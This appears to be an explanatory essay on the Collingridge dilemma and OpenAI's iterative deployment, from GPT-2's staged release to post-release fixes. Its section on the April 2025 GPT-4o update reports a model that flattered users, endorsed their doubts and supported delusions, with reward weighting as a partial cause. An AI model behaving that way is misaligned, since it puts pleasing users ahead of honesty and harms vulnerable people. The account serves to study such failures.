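# Iterative deployment: can releasing AI models step by step resolve the Collingridge dilemma?

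## The Collingridge dilemma and the remedy Collingridge proposed

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. People can still change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know how it will affect society. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British researcher in science and technology studies, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The dilemma has since become a standard reference in technology assessment. People now also raise it about artificial intelligence, and OpenAI offers step-by-step release as an answer.

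In the book's best-known passage, quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), Collingridge wrote that early on too little is known about a technology's consequences to justify control, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The first difficulty, the information problem, is that people do not know early on what harms a technology will cause, because its effects depend on wide use that has not happened yet. The second, the power problem, is that by the time people know about the harms, they are less able to change the technology to prevent them.

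Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it was easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today those effects are well known, but changing the car means changing the roads, fuel supplies and towns that grew up around it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on its track. They also point out that Collingridge was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", which matters for any technology that reaches millions of people within months.

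### Deciding under ignorance

Most attempts to escape the dilemma tackle the information problem by forecasting better and then regulating early based on the forecast, an approach Collingridge thought hopeless. Under the usual (Bayesian) theory of rational choice, a decision maker lists the possible outcomes, assigns a probability to each and chooses the option with the best expected result. Collingridge objected that nobody can list the possible outcomes of a new technology. The decision maker is therefore choosing under ignorance, which is worse than choosing under risk, where the odds are known.

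The objection draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing errors in its conjectures rather than by proving them. Collingridge applied this idea to policy. If nobody can show in advance that a decision about technology is right, policymakers should aim to find out soon when it is wrong and be able to correct it. He therefore largely set aside the information problem and worked on the power problem, which he did not think was hopeless.

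His remedy rests on a handful of concepts, and one invented example can illustrate them all. Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow. It can build one very large power station or add a small one each year.

Corrigibility is a property of decisions. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and when they can repair the damage fast and without great expense. The company that adds small stations learns within a year or two that the demand has not appeared, and it skips the next one. (AI researchers use the same word for an AI system's willingness to accept correction, which is a different matter.)

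Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy once a mistake is discovered. Cancelling next year's small station means breaking a few contracts, while abandoning the large one half-built means writing off most of the investment. When nobody can estimate control costs in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

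A technology is insensitive to error when making the wrong choice and later correcting it leaves people hardly worse off than making the right choice at the start. For example, if a company builds one small power station too many, the station sits idle for a while, but the company's final accounts barely change. Sensitivity to error depends largely on response time, which is the time it takes to discover and correct a mistake.

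Flexibility means keeping other options open. For example, a company must run several kinds of power station to be able to abandon one kind if it proves dangerous.

Collingridge treated correctable decisions, controllable systems and open options as different descriptions of the same thing. All three depend on monitoring, by which he meant continuous scrutiny of a decision's actual effects to find errors. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted this scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched, for as long as debate was possible.

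Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Many small power stations give up the economies of scale of one large one, and monitoring costs money whether or not it finds anything. (He sometimes used "control costs" for this advance payment as well as for the cost of the remedy.) Croy argues that if nobody in 1908 could foresee the car's effect on the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either, or the damage that monitoring would have averted. A developer who accepts Collingridge's advice therefore has to decide how much to spend on correctability without knowing how much is worthwhile. The mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. Where time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be the reasonable one.

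Collingridge had a partial reply. In *Critical Decision Making* (1982) he argued that one can judge a system's flexibility by inspecting the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right for comparing two designs, since ten small stations are plainly easier to abandon than one large one. But inspection does not tell the company how much extra to pay for the small ones. Croy concludes that some prediction is indispensable, and that it is usually available to some degree. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, because they had eighty years of experience with cars. On this view, the way out of the dilemma is a middle course in which slow development and early monitoring improve the forecasts as the technology grows. This doctrine is milder than Collingridge's,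 and it depends much more on how well experience with one technology carries over to the next.

### What makes a technology hard to correct

Collingridge spent much of his career studying technologies that had gone badly: prefabricated high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling list the features he found in them. The technologies took a long time to build, so mistakes surfaced late. They came in large units, so nobody could try them on a small scale first. They needed a lot of capital up front and relied on specialised infrastructure that had little other use. Each feature may make a technology cheaper to run if the original decision was right, but it lengthens the response time and raises the control cost if the decision was wrong.

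Collingridge and Margetts examined the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can also meet the criteria for inflexible technology, even though programmers can rewrite software without any physical construction. How hard such a system is to change depends on how much an organisation has built around the code.

Forecasts can make the problem worse. Collingridge described what he called the hedging circle, again using electricity as the example. Planners fear shortages, so they assume demand will grow generously and build for it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. Because the planners consider only the harm from a shortage, building more of the same kind of plant always appears safer than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered sources.

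Other obstacles are social. Competition between firms or states can narrow the options, because once everyone agrees on what the future looks like, rivals race to perfect the same design and nobody explores another. Experts add to the problem when nobody is in a position to criticise them. Collingridge complained that experts tend to be too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that pay for their advice. He pointed to unequal funding, official secrecy and fields dominated by a few authorities. His example of such dominance was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

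### Small steps and shared power

The remedy Collingridge proposed owes most to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" is the classic statement of incrementalism. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* counts the article among the most cited works in social science and lists the limits of human rationality first among its assumptions. Lindblom thought governments do better to make small changes to what already exists and see what happens, because no planner can grasp a whole social problem at once. These changes can still add up to a large one.

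Lindblom wanted decisions to be made in small steps, and he also wanted the people they would probably affect to take part. Each would press their own interests and adjust to the others, and he favored this bargaining because it catches the more serious mistakes that central planners make. Collingridge adopted both ideas. In *The Management of Scale* (1992) he wrote that learning by trial and error needs "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". He also concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally.

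Later writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but, as Genus and Stirling complain, say relatively little about power. Yet the argument depends partly on power being shared. A company that proceeds in small steps, watches the results and decides for itself what counts as a mistake meets Lindblom's condition that steps be small, but not his condition that power be shared. The people harmed may see an error where the company sees acceptable harm, and without some power over the decision they cannot force a correction.

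Collingridge did not explain how to identify the affected groups in advance, or how weak groups could exert influence against strong ones. Genus and Stirling add that incrementalism fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast and sweeping action. Liebert and Schmidt suggest that his criteria, taken seriously, could mean that nobody develops new technologies any more. That may be an overstatement, since much new technology arrives in small, reversible pieces, but giving every affected group a veto would certainly stop a great deal of development.

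### Where societies have kept control anyway

People have plainly managed to control some technologies, so the dilemma is false in its starkest form, which implies that nobody ever can. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, published in the UCLA Law Review, the legal scholar Edward Parson examines some four decades of environmental and safety regulation to see where control worked. He argues that the tension between knowledge and control is real, but much stronger in some cases than in others.

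Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is well understood, so regulators could limit its emissions without fully understanding the engine. They usually acted late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but the case for regulation grew as the damage did, and engineers showed that cleaner designs were affordable. Parson concedes that this pattern counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly before regulators catch up.

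Civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded for different reasons. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, so knowledge is poor, but control is strong because a limited number of competent organisations run the systems, engineers build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson reports no projected radiation deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. For Chernobyl the figures are roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected later ones, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. This record is awkward for Collingridge, who regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma, but it does not refute him. A low death toll shows that operators have managed the hazard, but it is little evidence of whether a country could cheaply reverse a reactor programme.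 Parson also notes that a few decades may be too short a test for rare disasters, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remain unresolved.

Parson's remaining group of possible successes is scientific research that some experts thought might be catastrophic, such as the first experiments in recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) in the early 1970s. Research communities were small, public agencies paid for much of the work, and scientists accepted a moratorium while they assessed the danger. Work resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Parson admits it is debatable whether this was due to good management or luck.

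Technologies were hardest to control when scientists had yet to discover how they caused harm. Chemists worked out only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and by then whole industries used them. Smog from car exhausts followed a similar course. Risks that depend on how people use a technology, such as dangerous driving linked to smartphones, have also been hard to control, because intervention has to reach millions of users rather than a few manufacturers. Broad, changing fields that the public treats as a single thing have been difficult too. Parson includes artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology among these, and warns that rules for such a field may restrict harmless uses, miss dangerous ones or become outdated after small technical changes.

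Parson selected the cases and the groups overlap, so they cannot show how often societies succeed. In these cases, success depended on either a harm of a known kind or a small number of controllable places where harm could arise. For technologies with neither advantage, Parson recommends acting earlier and on weaker evidence, with rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. These adjustable rules are close to Collingridge's remedy, but Parson would delegate more authority to technical experts, the group that Collingridge most wanted to expose to criticism.

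### Terms from AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automated process called training sets these numbers. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers do not write the resulting abilities line by line, so they find out what a model can do largely by trying it.

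Deployment means putting a model to real use, whether in a public chat service, in other companies' products or among the developer's own staff. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can later restrict, alter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a copy, and no one can recall the copies.

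Developers replace their models often, sometimes within months. A predecessor is an earlier model that a developer learns from, and a successor is the later model it applies those lessons to. The successor may be built by training the predecessor's weights further, or it may be a new model that shares little with the predecessor except its developer and name.

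## What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, releases its models in succession and tries to use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. It calls this practice iterative deployment. OpenAI does not name Collingridge in its two main statements on the subject, from 2023 and 2025, but the practice resembles an answer to his dilemma, because people find out what a technology does by using weak versions of it, and developers apply the findings before they build the strong ones. The company traces the idea to a model that it was at first unwilling to publish.

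### GPT-2, one model in four sizes

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It therefore withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

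OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment. It acknowledged that the decision might be wrong and that other researchers could build the same model. At best, withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. The company promised to revisit the question in six months but gave no schedule for releasing the rest.

In May, OpenAI released a second size of the model and introduced the term "staged release". It meant releasing a family of models gradually, so that people could study each one and its effects before the next came out.

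| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text, but no training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by the full model |

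*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that, between the stages, OpenAI formed partnerships with four research organisations, which could study the larger versions before the public had them. OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly because of press coverage, but OpenAI found few explicit plans and no clear evidence that they were sharing malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring reveals little about governments or skilled criminals.

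The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, and the one it released in November was about 95% accurate. It still published the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release*, 2019). Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it was completing the sequence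 to give the field a worked example of staged release.

At each stage OpenAI could hold back the next size of GPT-2, but it could not withdraw a size it had already published. Because people ran the model on their own machines, OpenAI had to infer what they were doing with it from public hearsay.

### From published weights to a hosted service

OpenAI removed both of these limits with its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 it gave developers access through an API, which let their software send requests to a model that stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could now monitor use directly and cut off people's access. It began with a private trial and widened access as it gained confidence in its monitoring. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, often in ways the company had not expected. In a later comment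 to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI similarly argued that it could not have disrupted hackers who were using its models if they had been running their own copies.

In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI extended the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it wanted to deploy weaker versions first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. The worry is that if the first very powerful system arrives without predecessors that people have used, its makers must get everything right at the first attempt. Releasing weaker systems first lets them make mistakes while the stakes are low.

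Like Collingridge, OpenAI pointed to the difficulty of prediction as a reason for learning this way. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning in advance was very difficult, and the best course was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It also argued that a gradual transition would let people experience the technology for themselves and give governments time to regulate it.

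In the same statement, OpenAI said it expected that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably end fast. If so, the time available for learning would be shortest when the models were most powerful, which fits poorly with the rest of the statement.

Two months later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI came close to stating the information problem outright. It wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. Its answer was to release each new system to a gradually larger group of people.

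OpenAI's leaders also considered making the steps smaller. In April 2023, co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that developers could release successive checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during a model's training, instead of infrequent large upgrades. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the suggestion on his website. Chief executive Sam Altman told a student, in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), that more capable models would need even more iterative release, but that it was not yet obvious how to do it.

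### The continuous world

OpenAI's fullest statement of the doctrine is *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025. (Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend.) OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

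OpenAI drew a different safety policy from each view of AI progress. If progress is discontinuous, today's models reveal little about the one that matters, so a developer can only practise by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI gave this as its reason for withholding GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the next system resembles the current one, and the way to make it safe is to learn from the one already in use. On this view, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

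OpenAI claimed three benefits for iterative deployment: developers learn how models go wrong and how people misuse them, society gets time to adapt, and people can enjoy what AI offers sooner. Letting people enjoy AI sooner is a reason to release a model, but it is irrelevant to Collingridge's dilemma, because people can enjoy a technology whether or not they can still change it. Learning how models go wrong and are misused is directly relevant to the information problem.

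Adaptation could ease the power problem or worsen it. If lawmakers use the time to write rules while models are weak, society keeps more control. But adaptation can also mean entrenchment, as people rearrange their work and habits around whatever the companies release. OpenAI seems to mean both, since in 2023 it mentioned adapting the economy and putting regulation in place close together.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from release also suits the company's commercial strategy. That is a reason for someone else to check whether OpenAI is really learning what it says it is, though it doesn't count against the argument itself.

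OpenAI qualified this approach, which its critics sometimes overlook. It tests models before release as well as after, and it warned against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned models by default. It wrote that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also acknowledged that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, in which case it might confine the model to a controlled setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI similarly said that if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

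### Staged release and limited deployment

People often use "iterative deployment" for any cautious rollout, which confuses three different practices. In iterative deployment, a developer uses lessons from one model to shape the next. In a staged release, the developer releases one model, or one family of models trained in the same way, in steps by size or by group of users. In limited deployment, a small, monitored group puts a model to real use before access widens. OpenAI staged the GPT-2 release by size, and its partners' early access came close to limited deployment, although they were studying the model more than using it.

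The distinction matters because it affects what the developer can examine. By August 2019 OpenAI already had the full GPT-2, so it could let researchers test that model before deciding whether to publish it. When a developer learns something from the public's use of one generation, the next may not exist yet and may differ in its training methods as well as its size, so the developer has to generalize much further from what it learned.

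Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), for the Fortune article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. Nolan also noted that OpenAI had left staged deployment out of its 2025 statement. The option of releasing a model to trusted users is similar, but OpenAI presented it as a measure for unusually dangerous future models, whereas starting with a small group of users had been routine with GPT-3.

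Staged release also raises the question of who gets access first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, recommended that a neutral third party choose the early users. Auditors chosen by the developer may seem to risk losing access if they publish unflattering results. Letting an independent board choose them would be a modest step towards the shared power that Collingridge wanted.

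### The argument in five premises

OpenAI has not set out its case as a formal argument. For iterative deployment to resolve the dilemma, though, five things have to be true:

1. Real use reveals harms that testing before release misses.
2. What developers learn from one model holds for its successor.
3. The lessons arrive before the successor does, and developers act on them.
4. Releasing a model leaves people able to change course afterwards.
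5. The mistakes made along the way are ones that society can survive and repair.

If use reveals harms, and the findings carry over to new models and arrive in time, developers no longer have to foresee each model's harms from scratch. That would greatly reduce the information problem. The power problem would remain, because the wide use that produces the knowledge may also make the technology hard to change. Without the fourth premise, developers using iterative deployment would knowingly create Collingridge's dilemma. The fifth premise is necessary for any learning by trial and error, because people can't apply what they learn from a mistake if it leaves no chance to try again.

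OpenAI's contrast between a continuous and a discontinuous world supports only part of this. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, findings are more likely to carry over, and the worst new mistake is likely to be only slightly worse than the previous one. But continuous progress can be so fast that lessons come too late, and it doesn't stop businesses and investors from becoming dependent on the product. A developer could therefore be right that AI improves continuously and still face the dilemma.

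OpenAI's argument also relies more on prediction than Collingridge's did. Besides wanting to be able to correct mistakes, OpenAI expects experience with one model to improve its forecasts about the next, which is closer to Croy's middle course.

### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped create the practice, gave the sharpest reply to the 2025 statement. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and was first author on the company's 2022 account of what it had learned from GPT-3. He praised most of the statement but accused OpenAI, in posts on X, of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

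Nolan quotes Brundage as writing that the release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment". OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared its lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage said that none of this had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

Brundage also rejected the suggestion that the company had been too careful. OpenAI's statement now refers to "outsized caution", but an early version apparently had "disproportionate", the word he attacked. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025), he asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate *ex ante*, given what people knew at the time. He conceded that with hindsight a full release would probably have been fine, but argued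 that this did not make it responsible to take the gamble in February 2019.

Brundage's larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts on them. Without that evidence, the company would keep releasing models. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI, and wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI he would be asking what it hoped to achieve by belittling caution in such a lopsided way.

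The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the history. OpenAI justified its caution by pointing to spam, fake news and impersonation, and it described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, which suggests it did not see the model as a leap. But his account slightly oversimplifies events. OpenAI withheld the model in February and moved to incremental release only in May, which MIT Technology Review reported at the time as a revision of the company's stance. GPT-2 was also partly a rehearsal, as OpenAI now maintains. In February the company expected safety concerns about publishing research to grow, and in November it completed the staged release largely to provide an example. However, a developer can rehearse for stronger models without expecting them to arrive in one jump.

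The burden of proof matters more than the history. Because a technology's harms are hard to predict before it is widely used, a rule that requires evidence of harm before slowing down will nearly always favour release. Collingridge would have asked which mistake is easier to undo. OpenAI could end a needless delay of GPT-2 at any time by publishing the weights, but nobody could recall them if publishing turned out to be a mistake.

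Delay also had drawbacks, and some researchers resented them. In 2019 The Gradient, an AI magazine, published an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, has since become warier of arguments based on predicted harm. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Clark wrote that people have a poor record of judging when AI risks will arrive, on what scale and how severely, and that this is a big problem when they use imagined risks to justify current policy. This is a good argument for observing what happens when people use a model, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights before anyone has done so.

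OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Its closest later answer is in *Our principles*, where Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He conceded much of Brundage's account of the history but did not answer Brundage's question about the information available in 2019. Altman also committed to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence came in, which is close to the burden of proof that Brundage wanted.

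### Sudden changes and the decision to stop

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with iterative deployment for the models of the time but disputed its underlying assumption. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argued that AI progress contains phase changes, points between one model and the next where existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, even if progress looks gradual on most measures. He listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, among the plausible past cases, based on impressions rather than measurements. His more serious prediction is that safety methods may fail just as models become capable enough for the failure to be disastrous, because the new capability causes both.

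Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had misunderstood the argument over ChatGPT. The company had written that people saw its release as a danger or as a chance to learn depending on whether they expected sudden or continuous progress. He thought the release mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use and spending across the industry, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. If he is right, the lessons OpenAI drew from its users were a small part of the release's effects compared with the growth of interests that now depend on further releases.

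The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, objected to learning by doing itself. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI instead treats uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and work things out on the way. The response overstates OpenAI's position when it implies that the company accepts only evidence gathered by building and releasing models. OpenAI wrote that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and it also tests in the laboratory. But the main objection still stands, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that killed everyone.

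Mowshowitz did not want developers to wait for certainty. He distinguished open iterative deployment, where the developer publishes the model's weights, from closed iterative deployment, where it keeps them. He argued that a developer who keeps the weights can responsibly move faster because it has better options if something goes wrong. He cited GPT-2 as a model that could be tried out and still turned off, but this is only partly right, because OpenAI could withhold the larger versions but had already released the smaller ones. Above all, he wrote, iterative deployment is worthwhile only "if you use it in part to figure out when to stop".

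OpenAI accepts in principle that it may have to stop, and it paused some of its work in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. But it did not say in either of its two main statements what observation would make it stop. In 2023 it listed kinds of harm that could outweigh the benefits, but set no threshold for any of them. In 2025 it left the hard trade-offs to its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on dangerous capabilities that OpenAI writes and revises itself.

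## What public release has revealed that testing missed

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment starts from the claim that real use reveals harms that testing before release misses. Before release, developers score a new model on prepared sets of questions, hire specialists to provoke it into dangerous behaviour (red teaming), and have experienced staff talk to it. Many faults have still come to light only after release. These faults alone don't quite establish the claim, because if a reasonable test would have caught a fault, developers could have found it through better testing without exposing the public to it.

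### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a version that proved sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing people ahead of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

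OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes to how the model used people's feedback and its memory of earlier conversations, as well as more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused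 too much on short-term feedback.

The update did well on nearly every check. It generally scored well on the prepared tests, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users while the rest kept the old version, and those who got it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, explicitly discourages it.

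Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Staff watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had noticed too, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

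The episode lasted about five days from first rollout to full reversal. The release was a very corrigible decision by Collingridge's standards, because OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and still had the old version. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the faulty version reached a very large number of people even in a few days.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the measurements looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. These changes seem to have improved the next main model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, which became the default in August,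 was less sycophantic.

OpenAI could probably have discovered the flattery without the public's help. It knew of the risk and had a written rule against it, and a set of prompts inviting praise for bad ideas would very likely have exposed the problem before launch. Release did teach the company how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. That use made sycophancy much more dangerous than it would have been in a coding tool.

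The A/B test poses another problem for the premise. It drew on real use but gave a misleading result, because people can like an answer that is bad for them.

### Heavy users and people in distress

Some of the trouble began before the April update. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The emails came from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and thought it was revealing deep truths about the cosmos.

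OpenAI had by then carried out its first study of how the chatbot affected people's emotional wellbeing. The study was prompted by a more humanlike voice that the company unveiled in May 2024. Early outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when it used this voice, and told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT then analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. To their surprise, the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

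Lonely or unwell people may turn to a chatbot more, so the pattern does not establish that heavy use caused the harm. But a test that grades single answers could not have found the pattern, because it only appears over weeks of use. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion was set aside for months, until reports arrived of how badly some users had been affected.

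OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users showed signs of trouble. The percentages are tiny, but 0.15% of the 500 million weekly users the company had reported in April is 750,000 people.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
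| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in poor responses in live use, compared with the August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Drop in poor responses to hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test: August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test: October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

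OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to count, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when real cases are few. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses.

The automated scores show the largest gains but are the least reliable evidence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August model launched, so the company ran them on it afterwards. It had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low starting score was almost guaranteed. It also used the same written guidelines to train the new version and to track its progress. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence and show a smaller but still substantial improvement. Outside OpenAI, the MIT lab also found the new model significantly better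 in simulated mental health crises, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, though it still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

So a later model did benefit, about seven months after the March emails. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. GPT-5 had launched in August without either test, even though the study of heavy users had provided evidence of the problem five months earlier.

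### What investigators learn from misuse

Developers foresaw most kinds of deliberate misuse. OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 already included propaganda, spam and impersonation. Developers have learned from public use who misuses models, how, and how successfully.

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. By the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it had disrupted more than 40 networks and had mostly seen people using AI to speed up old methods. Many influence campaigns failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, whose operators generated posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response.

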